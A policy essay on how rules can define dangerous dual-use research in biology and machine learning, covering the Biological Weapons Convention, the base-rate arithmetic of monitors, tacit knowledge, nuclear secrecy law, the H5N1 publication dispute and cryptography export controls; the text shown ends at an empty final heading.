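# Separating dangerous capabilities from general inquiry in biology and machine learning

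## What a rule against dangerous research has to define

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but its results or methods could also be used to do harm. Most writing on it concerns the life sciences. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term to peaceful work that could produce knowledge, methods, products or technologies open to deliberate misuse, and adds that the same principles hold in other sciences. WHO keeps a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could turn to harm with little or no modification. A great deal of ordinary biology fits the wide term, and it is difficult to say which much smaller part of it also fits the narrow one.

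The influenza virus, for example, keeps changing, so virologists study which changes let it escape the immunity that a vaccine provides. Manufacturers use the results to prepare the next vaccine, but an attacker could use the same results to learn what kind of change defeats the current one.

Software security presents a comparable case in machine learning. An AI model that quickly finds flaws in programs helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders repair the flaws first. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that overly broad restrictions on such models could weaken security by slowing the spread of defensive tools. They describe the same problem in biology, where some of the AI capabilities that could help a weapons developer also help medical researchers.

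A government, funder or company that wants to forbid or monitor the dangerous part of this work has to define it. The definition can be based on knowledge, meaning particular facts, ideas, publications or whole fields, or on inputs to the work, such as synthetic DNA, data or computing power. It can also be based on purpose, meaning the aim of the work, or on capability, meaning what an organism, a model or a project can do or would make possible. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses a capability-based definition, listing the outcomes that make gain-of-function research (research that gives an organism a new or stronger property) dangerous.

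### Purpose, and why it is hard to monitor

Purpose seems the natural way to define dangerous research, since it separates the vaccine researcher from the attacker. The main treaty on the subject, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, uses this approach. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins if their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It names no organisms or techniques, so it has not needed revising as biology has changed. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) argue that it already covers pathogens designed with AI, because the treaty's test is use, regardless of the technology involved.

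Compliance is harder to check, because the same experiment can belong to an offensive or a defensive programme. In November 1969 the United States gave up offensive biological weapons. The presidential memorandum that recorded the decision confined the country's programme to defensive research and development, but it also allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where planners needed it to work out defences. This exception was reasonable, since nobody can design a detector or a vaccine against an attack without some idea of what the attack would be.

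The treaty's drafters did not solve this problem. An early British draft would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left out the word "research". In 1970 a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute looked for features that would distinguish offensive from defensive work. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* recounts the conclusion that one could perhaps tell them apart, but largely by knowing or suspecting the purpose of the whole national programme. This is circular for an inspector, who examines the experiments to learn their purpose but has to know that purpose to interpret them.

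Officials tried to apply the criterion anyway in a 2002 dispute over Cuba. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research and development effort, but offered no evidence. Secretary of State Colin Powell then qualified the charge, saying that Washington was not claiming Cuba had weapons, only that it had the capacity and capability to do such research. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* objects that, by that test, nearly every country in Europe would be accused. Bolton's charge was about Cuba's purpose, but officials were prepared to defend only the claim about its capability.

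Outsiders can see laboratories, equipment and publications, and these are mostly the same in a peaceful programme and a hostile one. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, adds that an offensive programme would probably pretend to be peaceful. Dutch delegates said in 1992 that nobody should expect a biological weapons centre to be labelled as one. States tried through the 1990s to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The talks collapsed in 2001, and verification did not return to the treaty's formal agenda until member states set up a working group for 2023 to 2026.

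One response is to judge research by signs an inspector can observe instead of by its purpose. Bijl and colleagues propose scoring each facility on four: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. The average score places the facility in one of four tiers, and the worst tier could justify a formal investigation. No one has to prove hostile intent. But the scores largely measure how well people run a laboratory. A careless but innocent laboratory will score badly, and Bijl and colleagues accept that their scheme can blur the line between accidental failures and deliberate violations. The opposite error seems at least as worrying, because a disciplined weapons programme with good safety committees and complete paperwork could score well unless inspectors caught it concealing something, which was the original difficulty.

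### What a workable definition must do

The treaty's criterion is a good definition in one respect and a poor one in another. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists requirements for legal definitions, drawn from European and American law. The list fits biology and AI equally well, and with small changes it yields five tests that a rule-maker's definition should pass.

The definition has to name something observable, because a monitor can only match what it can detect. A monitor here is any person or program that checks activity against a definition and raises an alarm at a match. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) distinguish conceptual definitions, which say what a thing is, from operational ones, which a regulator can apply to a case. The Biological Weapons Convention has a conceptual definition of a biological weapon but no agreed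 operational one.

The definition should also catch most dangerous work, with few misses, and spare most harmless work, with few false alarms. A careless definition can fail both ways at once. Schuett considers definitions of AI as a system able to achieve goals in the world. They include game-playing programs, which need no regulation. They exclude a self-driving car that is dangerous because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, since the same failure means that it does not achieve its goals.

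People must also be able to tell in advance whether the rule covers them. European law requires this under the principle of legal certainty. In American law, a statute is void for vagueness if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926. This test is hard to meet in rules about research. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, so a system that relies on them to report it may miss some cases. Rule-makers also can't count on settled vocabulary. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that even "AI model" and "AI system" lack clear and consistent definitions, although the European Union's AI Act gives different duties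 to the providers of each.

Lastly, the definition should stay valid as technology changes. WHO names the speed of science, which often advances faster than the rules, as one of the main difficulties in governing dual-use research. Schuett advises building a definition only from elements that are unlikely to change soon.

No definition does well on all five requirements, partly because a flexible definition tends to be vague. When Schuett graded the existing definitions of AI, flexibility was the only requirement they clearly met. Some had lasted for decades, probably because they were vague. The Convention's criterion has lasted for a similar reason, since it does not refer to technique. Anyone can check a case against a list of named organisms or a fixed amount of computing power, but such a rule starts to go out of date on the day it is published. Schuett proposes that AI regulators stop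 trying to define "AI" and instead name the sources of risk they care about, whether technical approaches, applications or capabilities. This is more precise, but it requires the regulator to know where the risk comes from.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Sparing harmless work matters even when the stakes are high, because a monitor that fails to do so is also of little use for catching dangerous work. The reason is the base rate, the share of monitored activity that is dangerous. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate monitor produces alarms that are nearly all false.

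The quantity to watch is the share of alarms that are real:

share of alarms that are real = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

As an illustration, suppose that a company's AI service receives 10 million queries, of which 100 are dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. If the company's monitor catches 95% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise 95 true alarms and 99,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be real.

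Catching more of the dangerous queries hardly helps, because a perfect detector would find all 100 but still raise the same 99,999 false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At 0.01%, a hundred times lower, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms alongside its 95 true ones, so roughly 9% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, it could raise only 95 false alarms in nearly 10 million harmless queries, or about one in 105,000.

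*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general form. Write p for the base rate, t for the share of dangerous cases that the monitor catches, and f for the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If the share of cases that are dangerous, p, is tiny, most alarms will be false unless the false-alarm rate, f, is also tiny. For half the alarms to be real, f has to fall to about the size of p.

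Doctors know this problem from screening for disease. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats a standard example in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive once have cancer, even though the 1% base rate is a thousand times higher than the one in the query example.

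False alarms take time to review. At ten minutes per alarm, the first monitor's alarms would take one reviewer more than eight years of full-time work, and the second's less than five weeks. False alarms also wear down the people who receive them, who may come to ignore true alarms too. Something like this may already happen in American courts, where judges see scores meant to predict rare violence by defendants. An earlier study found that introducing one such tool barely changed how many people judges detained, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) suggests that judges may sense how little information a "high-risk" flag provides.

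How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm sets off. If it only prompts a second, more careful check, it may be acceptable for just 9% of alarms to be correct. If it closes a laboratory or starts a prosecution, that rate means ten innocent people suffer for each guilty one. The problem is worst for proposals to keep technology under lasting surveillance, since these would cover the largest amount of harmless activity.

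A narrower definition improves the arithmetic in two ways. A tighter description matches fewer harmless cases, which lowers the false-alarm rate. A rule can also shrink the pool that it monitors, which raises the base rate. Suppose that the company watches only the 100,000 queries that touch on a short list of hazardous topics, and that 80 of the 100 dangerous queries are among them. The cruder monitor, with its 1% false-alarm rate, now performs almost as well as the one that was a hundred times better:

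| What the company monitors | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous queries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million queries, 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% | 5 |
| All 10 million queries, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% | 5 |
| 100,000 queries on listed topics, 1% false-alarm rate | 76 | about 1,000 | about 7% | 24 |

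As the last column shows, twenty dangerous queries now fall outside the definition, where no monitor checks them, and the monitor misses another four inside it. The company has given up little if the list covers the worst harms and the twenty are minor, but there is no reason to expect them to be minor. They will include any hazard that nobody foresaw when drafting the list, however grave, and the work of anyone who has read the definition and taken care to stay outside it.

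## Why hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap

A short list of hazardous topics works only if hazardous knowledge is concentrated in a few areas that rule-makers can identify in advance. Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology and machine learning is instead spread through ordinary research. Biologists who work against disease have to ask many of the questions an attacker would ask. Machine-learning researchers mostly work on general methods, which improve both harmless and harmful abilities.

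### Shared questions in biology

Most viruses that make people ill once infected only animals. In *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, Barclay explains that preparing for a pandemic therefore means predicting which animal viruses are closest to making the same jump. Some may be ready now, while others have many evolutionary steps to go. Virologists try to work out what lets a virus enter a new host, multiply there and pass from one person to the next. Surveillance laboratories can use these findings to look for warning signs in samples from farms, but the same findings would interest someone who wanted to start an outbreak.

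Even reassuring results come from this kind of work. After a strain of bird flu appeared in dairy cows for the first time in 2024, researchers at Imperial College London reported two findings that health authorities needed: the strain had adapted to multiply in mammalian cells, which moved it closer to being adapted to humans, but its adaptations to the udder made it less likely to spread through the air.

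Some of this research involves engineering dangerous viruses, and Barclay accepts that it carries risks. Researchers often begin with a milder relative of the virus they care about, and their risk assessments state both what they will do and what they will not. These precautions make accidents less likely, but they do less to prevent misuse of the results, because a finding from the milder virus is useful only if it also applies to the deadly one.

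Research can also produce hazardous results unintentionally. In the best-known case, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw in Australia were using a genetically modified mousepox virus to try to make a contraceptive vaccine for controlling mice. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the modified virus killed even mice that had been vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result, published in 2001, raised the worry that a similar change to smallpox might defeat the human vaccine.

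The researchers thought it better to publish the finding than suppress it. The head of their institution, Australia's national science agency, consulted the government, which did not object. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, officials found no breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. That was to be expected, because the Convention's definition is based on purpose and the purpose of this work was pest control. The government also reasoned that another group might make a comparable change to a contagious virus without realising what could follow, and that publication would warn others of the risk.

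The journal had printed similar papers in 1996 and 1998, and Jackson later pointed to four earlier papers in which a comparable change had made a related virus deadlier. A reviewer who knew these papers might have foreseen the danger. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers carry out thousands of experiments a year that genetically modify organisms and viruses, and some are bound to give unexpected results. Reviewers who check only proposals will miss these, so someone also has to review the results.

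### Shared methods in machine learning

The hazards biologists have recognised are usually tied to something specific, such as one organism or the ability to escape a vaccine, so a reviewer can ask whether a proposed experiment involves it. Most machine learning research has no comparable feature for a reviewer to check.

Developers train a general-purpose language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which may include virology papers, recipes, court judgments and computer code. Every prediction adjusts the same large set of numbers, whatever the subject. A researcher who finds a better way to adjust them, or to remove duplicates and junk from the text, will tend to reduce the model's errors on all of these subjects at once. The researcher may test the improvement on a small model and record only the average error, with nothing about viruses or computer break-ins.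 Any dangerous ability appears later, when a developer applies the method to a much larger model, and even then somebody has to test for it.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that general-purpose models had advanced substantially since May 2024 both in general scientific reasoning and in tests of biological weapons expertise. Shared methods would produce this pattern, but it does not prove a common cause, because developers could have trained harder on biology in particular.

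Methods developed in one field are also used in others. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that techniques similar to those that predict protein shapes are now used in weather forecasting, medical imaging and the design of new proteins. A project can also change from beneficial to harmful with little new research. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed within hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. The hard part was building a model that could search chemistry well, and that was ordinary pharmaceutical research.

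The contrast between biology and machine learning is one of degree. Biology also has general methods, such as reading and editing genes, that serve almost every project, and some AI models are specialised enough to resemble the biological case. Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, stress that what a biological model can do is closely tied to the type of data used to train it, so a reviewer can infer something about a model's capabilities if a team is training it on pathogen data. Separating hazardous from ordinary knowledge is hardest for general-purpose models and the research on training methods behind them.

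### A small core or a gradient

Biosecurity researchers disagree about how far the overlap extends. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse hazardous requests, presents the narrow view that dangerous knowledge is a tiny and identifiable part of biology. The best argument for this view is that a catastrophe would require a series of separate achievements. Chan and colleagues list several, from predicting a protein's structure to constructing a viable organism, and observe that a new organism is not dangerous merely because it is new. To do large-scale harm, it would probably also need several other traits, such as the ability to spread easily and cause severe disease. Most of biology, including much of virology, is far from that combination.

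The narrow view does not require settling every borderline case. If the worst hazards sit in a small core, a rule can restrict that core and leave the rest of biology open, with little harm to science. It also has the arithmetical advantage of applying to a small pool. Bloomfield and colleagues take this approach, sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much each type is expected to contribute to worrying capabilities in an AI model. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of some kind at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

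A core of hazardous knowledge can exist without anyone having defined it. *BioTIER* acknowledges that it is hard to build strong safeguards that leave science usable without a clear definition of hazardous information. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance existed on which data poses meaningful risks, so some leading AI developers were making their best guess.

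Others doubt that there is a boundary to find. The US National Research Council popularised the "dual use" label in 2004. About a decade later, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the label had failed to mark out clearly which research needed extra scrutiny. Chan and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they sorted the uses of AI in biology into tiers of risk. They rated protein design as moderate by itself, but higher if the user can also obtain synthetic DNA, works inside a trusted institution, or has a laboratory that runs without much supervision. On this gradient view, the danger of a piece of knowledge depends on what else the user has, so it can't be judged from the knowledge alone.

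Published papers can also jointly imply an idea that no single paper contains. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to blood thickness, and others linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication linked fish oil to Raynaud's directly. Swanson combined the two findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment, without running an experiment.

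A hazard could arise from combining papers that are each harmless. A censor who read 1,000 papers one at a time might correctly pass every one. But 1,000 papers contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to review. King raises the same concern about AI-controlled laboratory robots, because a planning program may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence.

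Ordinary pieces of knowledge can combine into something hazardous, but this is a weaker argument against drawing any boundary than it seems. Nearly all such combinations are meaningless, and an attacker has to find the rare harmful one among them. The difficulty of that search has offered some protection, but it may not continue to, because language models are good at this kind of reading. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) notes that, unlike a search engine, they can draw together knowledge from many sources and point out things the user did not know to ask about. As they get better at this, the argument against a boundary gets stronger.

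The two views conflict less than they seem to, because dangerous outcomes may be few and easy to describe even though the routes to them involve ordinary science. In the mousepox case, anyone could describe the hazardous property in a sentence after the event, but a list of forbidden topics would probably not have included pest control in mice. A rule-maker can reasonably define the finished hazard narrowly, as long as nobody expects that definition to cover the knowledge used to produce it.

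### Whether skill matters more than written knowledge

Both sides of that dispute assume that written knowledge is what makes an attack possible. Scholars of past weapons programmes think this is largely a mistake. They emphasise tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, an attacker could read every hazardous paper and still fail, and the overlap would matter much less.

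*The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (Vogel, 2013) questioned the common belief that biotechnology was "deskilling", or becoming so routine that people with little training could do it. That belief rested partly on an experiment reported in 2002, in which American virologists assembled a virus from commercially available materials. The materials were fairly easy to buy, but success depended on a feel for when one preparation was ready, which the team had acquired through practice. Others who lacked this skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials. Vogel also cited case studies in which new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to mature, but those studies followed commercial products, and a weapon need not meet a commercial standard.

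Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, draws evidence from past weapons programmes. A Soviet institute in Russia designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which needed five years to produce it. Staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years of testing. The staff were professionals with state support. A covert group would start with less expertise, and having to hide would make it harder to learn.

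Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments stop at the design of an agent. Turning an agent into a weapon also involves production and delivery, and each later stage requires different skills. On this account, no individual can hold all the necessary knowledge, because some of it belongs to teams and disappears when they break up.

The usual reply is that technology is eroding the barrier of tacit knowledge, as some biologists have long intended. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 study of how policy analysts treat the subject, quotes a description of synthetic biology as a well-funded assault on the need for tacit knowledge. More recently, Richard Moulange argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that AI is ending the barrier. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous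 Scientific Discovery*, are more cautious. They call specialised expertise and tacit knowledge one of the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and warn that AI systems connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted people bypass it.

Sandbrink's version is the most useful because it separates kinds of tacit knowledge. Physical skill, such as practised handling of laboratory tools, may remain largely out of an AI assistant's reach. But an assistant could supply unrecorded adjustments to a procedure, since an expert could put them into words. Sandbrink thinks an assistant could also lower the barrier of "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining expertise from several fields.

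Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also uses the word "communal", but for knowledge that a team creates by working together and that no member fully possesses. Much of the disagreement depends on this distinction. A model trained on the literature of ten fields may well replace a meeting of ten specialists, but it is much less clear that it can replace what ten people have learned from working in the same lab for two years.

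Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that a novice cannot detect, which will matter less as models make fewer errors. Another objection is that even perfect instructions do not give a novice skill or adapt to local conditions, and better text alone does not solve that problem.

Automation might reduce the need for tacit knowledge in laboratory work. King shows that ordinary protocols leave out many details. For example, an instruction to shake a yeast culture overnight does not give the speed, the number of hours or the vessel. Robots need these details specified, so automating a procedure turns some tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge that anyone with the same equipment can reuse. Robots can now perform most routine operations in biology and chemistry laboratories, but technicians still load them, move samples and clear faults, and a small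 change of equipment may require extensive reprogramming. The operators and biosecurity experts interviewed for *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* reported that complex procedures still need considerable human intervention, though AI may reduce this over time.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped more with digital tasks than with physical ones, and a randomised trial found no significant gain in novices' ability to complete laboratory work. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. In a recent essay, Vogel still regards AI-enabled biological weapons as a distant possibility. Vogel adds that AI systems that search for treaty violations rely on recorded data, so they cannot assess a weapons programme's tacit knowledge. If the scholars are right that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, monitoring papers and purchase records will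 miss the more important part of a programme's capability.

The tacit-knowledge argument is stronger for novices than for experts. Sandbrink also distinguishes between language models and biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to design proteins or other agents. Language models mainly convey information, so they could bring existing capabilities within reach of more people. Biological design tools mainly extend what a skilled person can make, so they increase the worst harm that anyone could do. A lack of laboratory skills limits what a novice can do with a chatbot's advice, but an experienced laboratory with a better design tool already has those skills.

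In 2023, design tools could design only proteins with fairly simple functions. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since used them to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has shown the same for a new human pathogen. Chatbots and design tools are also merging, as Sandbrink expected. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude has designed new proteins autonomously, and laboratory tests have confirmed that they work. A rule that covers chatbots for the information they provide and design tools for what they can create will have to account for systems that do both.

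## Defining the danger by knowledge: secrecy, publication and export rules

A government can restrict written knowledge before anyone has bought equipment or grown anything, though that knowledge may not be enough to build a weapon. A knowledge-based rule covers a class of information, such as how atomic weapons work, and restricts producing it, publishing it or passing it to foreigners. Someone has to define the class, decide whether a given document belongs to it, and decide when the document no longer does.

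Classification makes information a state secret, and it normally covers work that a government does or pays for. Export controls let people keep the information but require a licence to send it abroad, and American rules can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same building as an export. Under prior review, an official or a panel reads a paper before a journal prints it. The Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises the US Congress, set out the options when lawmakers feared that terrorists might use published research. The government could continue to classify selected results, let scientists agree on their own rules as they had at Asilomar, rely on journals to screen articles, or have funding agencies review the work. Supporters of selective classification argued that new restrictions would only hurt science and that published results were of limited use to terrorists.

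### Secret from the moment of creation

The broadest American rule of this kind is in the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called Restricted Data. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) give its definition as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on using that material to produce energy.

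Ordinarily an official has to decide that a document is secret, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, whoever thought of it, until officials remove it from the category. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires them to do so when they find that publication would pose no "undue risk" to national security. The practice dates from the Manhattan Project. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that the project treated all atomic-energy information as classified from birth, and that nobody thought much about the principles until officials considered releasing some of it near the end of the war. In principle, such a rule misses little dangerous information, but it starts with an enormous number of false alarms, which officials then have to clear piece by piece.

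In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin political magazine, planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked from unclassified sources. His use of these sources made no difference to the government's case. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information, only that the article met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required.

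In March 1979, federal judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (Warren, 1979). The First Amendment encyclopedia published by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU) counts this among the few American decisions to stop a story before publication.

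The magazine's lawyers asked the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction. According to a later opinion in the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), they argued that the article's three central concepts were already in the public domain, so the injunction could not keep other countries from learning them. The court refused. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which another amateur described much of the same material, and the government abandoned the case. According to *Born secret*, a reference article on the doctrine, the case ended as moot, with no definitive ruling. It is still unclear whether American courts would let the government suppress information that a private person had worked out independently.

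The injunction held for about six months. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, so working out the concepts can't have been much of a barrier to a determined state. The public also learned from the lawsuit that Morland had got something important right.

### Strict control of narrow areas

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with Western technology, and some suspected that universities were leaking it. In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that a workable balance between science and security was difficult to find. The speech set off a wide debate, according to Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University who led a panel on the question.

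The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that a lot of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but found that universities and open research contributed little to this. It also doubted that the Soviets could soon get much direct military benefit from American science, and pointed out that openness gave Americans access to Soviet science in return. The National Academies panel concluded that most university research should be unrestricted. Government should restrict work on a technology only if all of these conditions hold:

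- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

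The panel expected a few projects to meet every condition and still not warrant classification. For these it allowed written agreements with limited terms. A funding agency could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in the research, but not from university buildings or classes. It could also read certain manuscripts at the same time as the publisher and ask for changes within 60 days, though the university kept the right to publish.

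This filter is demanding because work that fails any one condition stays open. The last condition seems the most important for judging other knowledge-based rules. Silencing the only group that knows something can keep it secret, but when several groups know it or are close to finding it, silencing one of them mainly puts that group at a disadvantage.

President Reagan adopted a simpler version in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It stated that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the government was to classify it, which on paper left no category between unrestricted and classified.

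The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. That boundary is fairly easy to observe, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the results are. A paper on a deadlier virus is fundamental research if virologists normally publish such papers. The directive protects it unless somebody notices the hazard and classifies the work in time, which nobody would have had a reason to do for a project on mouse contraception.

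The government reaffirmed the policy in 2001, and FAS (2010) reported a Pentagon memo that again called classification the only appropriate mechanism. But the directive allows restrictions under other statutes, including export controls, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described a loophole in it early on. Sponsors also bypassed the policy through contracts. After 2001, an AAU/COGR Task Force, set up by associations of American research universities, reported a significant increase in awards whose terms limited publication or required approval before foreign nationals could take part. These terms brought back the grey area without the limits that Corson's panel had put on it.

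### The two influenza papers

The lack of a middle category caused trouble in 2011, when two teams finished studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health funded both studies, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. The virus had mostly infected people who handled birds, but the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives an estimated death rate of about 60% among known human cases. Some critics feared a laboratory accident, and others feared that publication would help an attacker.

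That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals Science and Nature print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Researchers and health officials with a good reason to see the details would be able to ask for them.

Nobody found a way to carry out the second half of this plan. No office existed to decide who had a good reason to see the details, and any such office would have had to judge applicants worldwide, including in countries where the virus was circulating and laboratories needed to know which changes to watch for. American law made things harder. The work was unclassified, so people might have obtained the missing details through freedom-of-information requests. Export rules exempted openly published research, so withholding the details might have required the teams to get licences to share them with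 foreign colleagues. The results had also begun to spread, since Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

In February 2012 a meeting at WHO concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than redaction. The advisory board considered revised manuscripts in March and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

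The Dutch government used export law instead, and told Fouchier to get a licence before sending the revised manuscript to the American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without settling whether the requirement was lawful. European governments may therefore have more power over scientific manuscripts than the American government does, but the case does not establish this.

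It is hard to say whether publication did any harm, because no attack is known to have used the papers, but that would probably also be true if the journals had redacted them. The clearer lesson is that the board entered the dispute late, when the experiments were over and many people already knew the results.

### Cryptography from the 1970s to the 1990s

Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages, has been the longest test of whether a government can control ideas in a mathematical field. Using a discovery in cryptography requires no dangerous material and very little tacit knowledge, so a competent reader can often apply a result directly from the published paper. The case for secrecy should therefore be as strong in cryptography as in any other field.

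Government agencies did most of the serious work in cryptography until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical system based on it. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, already had both. James Ellis had conceived the idea there by 1970, and Clifford Cocks had found essentially the RSA method in 1973. The agency kept this work secret until 1997, but its lead lasted only four to six years because outsiders found the same mathematics independently.

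The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, was alarmed by the academic work. In 1977 one of its employees warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that papers at a coming conference might break arms-export law. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. In 1981 a group that included academics and the NSA's top lawyer proposed voluntary prior review, in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice.

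The NSA objected to few papers, and the arrangement was tolerable for people who wanted to cooperate, but it could not deal with anyone else. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, but a critic of the agency got a copy and posted it online.

Export controls on encryption were compulsory. The United States listed encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market products only if the products used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher searched enough of them in eight days to break a message protected by the export version of a popular web browser. The State Department also let people export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but refused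 a licence for a disk containing the same programs.

Daniel Bernstein challenged these controls in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department said he would need a licence to export them. He argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow such restraints. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed.

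A district judge agreed with Bernstein in 1996, as did an appeal panel in 1999, by two votes to one. The full appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules so that people could generally post public encryption source code online after notifying officials. The case ended without a final ruling. Another appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, though this protection still allows some regulation of what code does.

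The export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which was part of their purpose. They also left weak ciphers in software for years after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many modern websites to use these ciphers.

### Cryptography again, in December 2026

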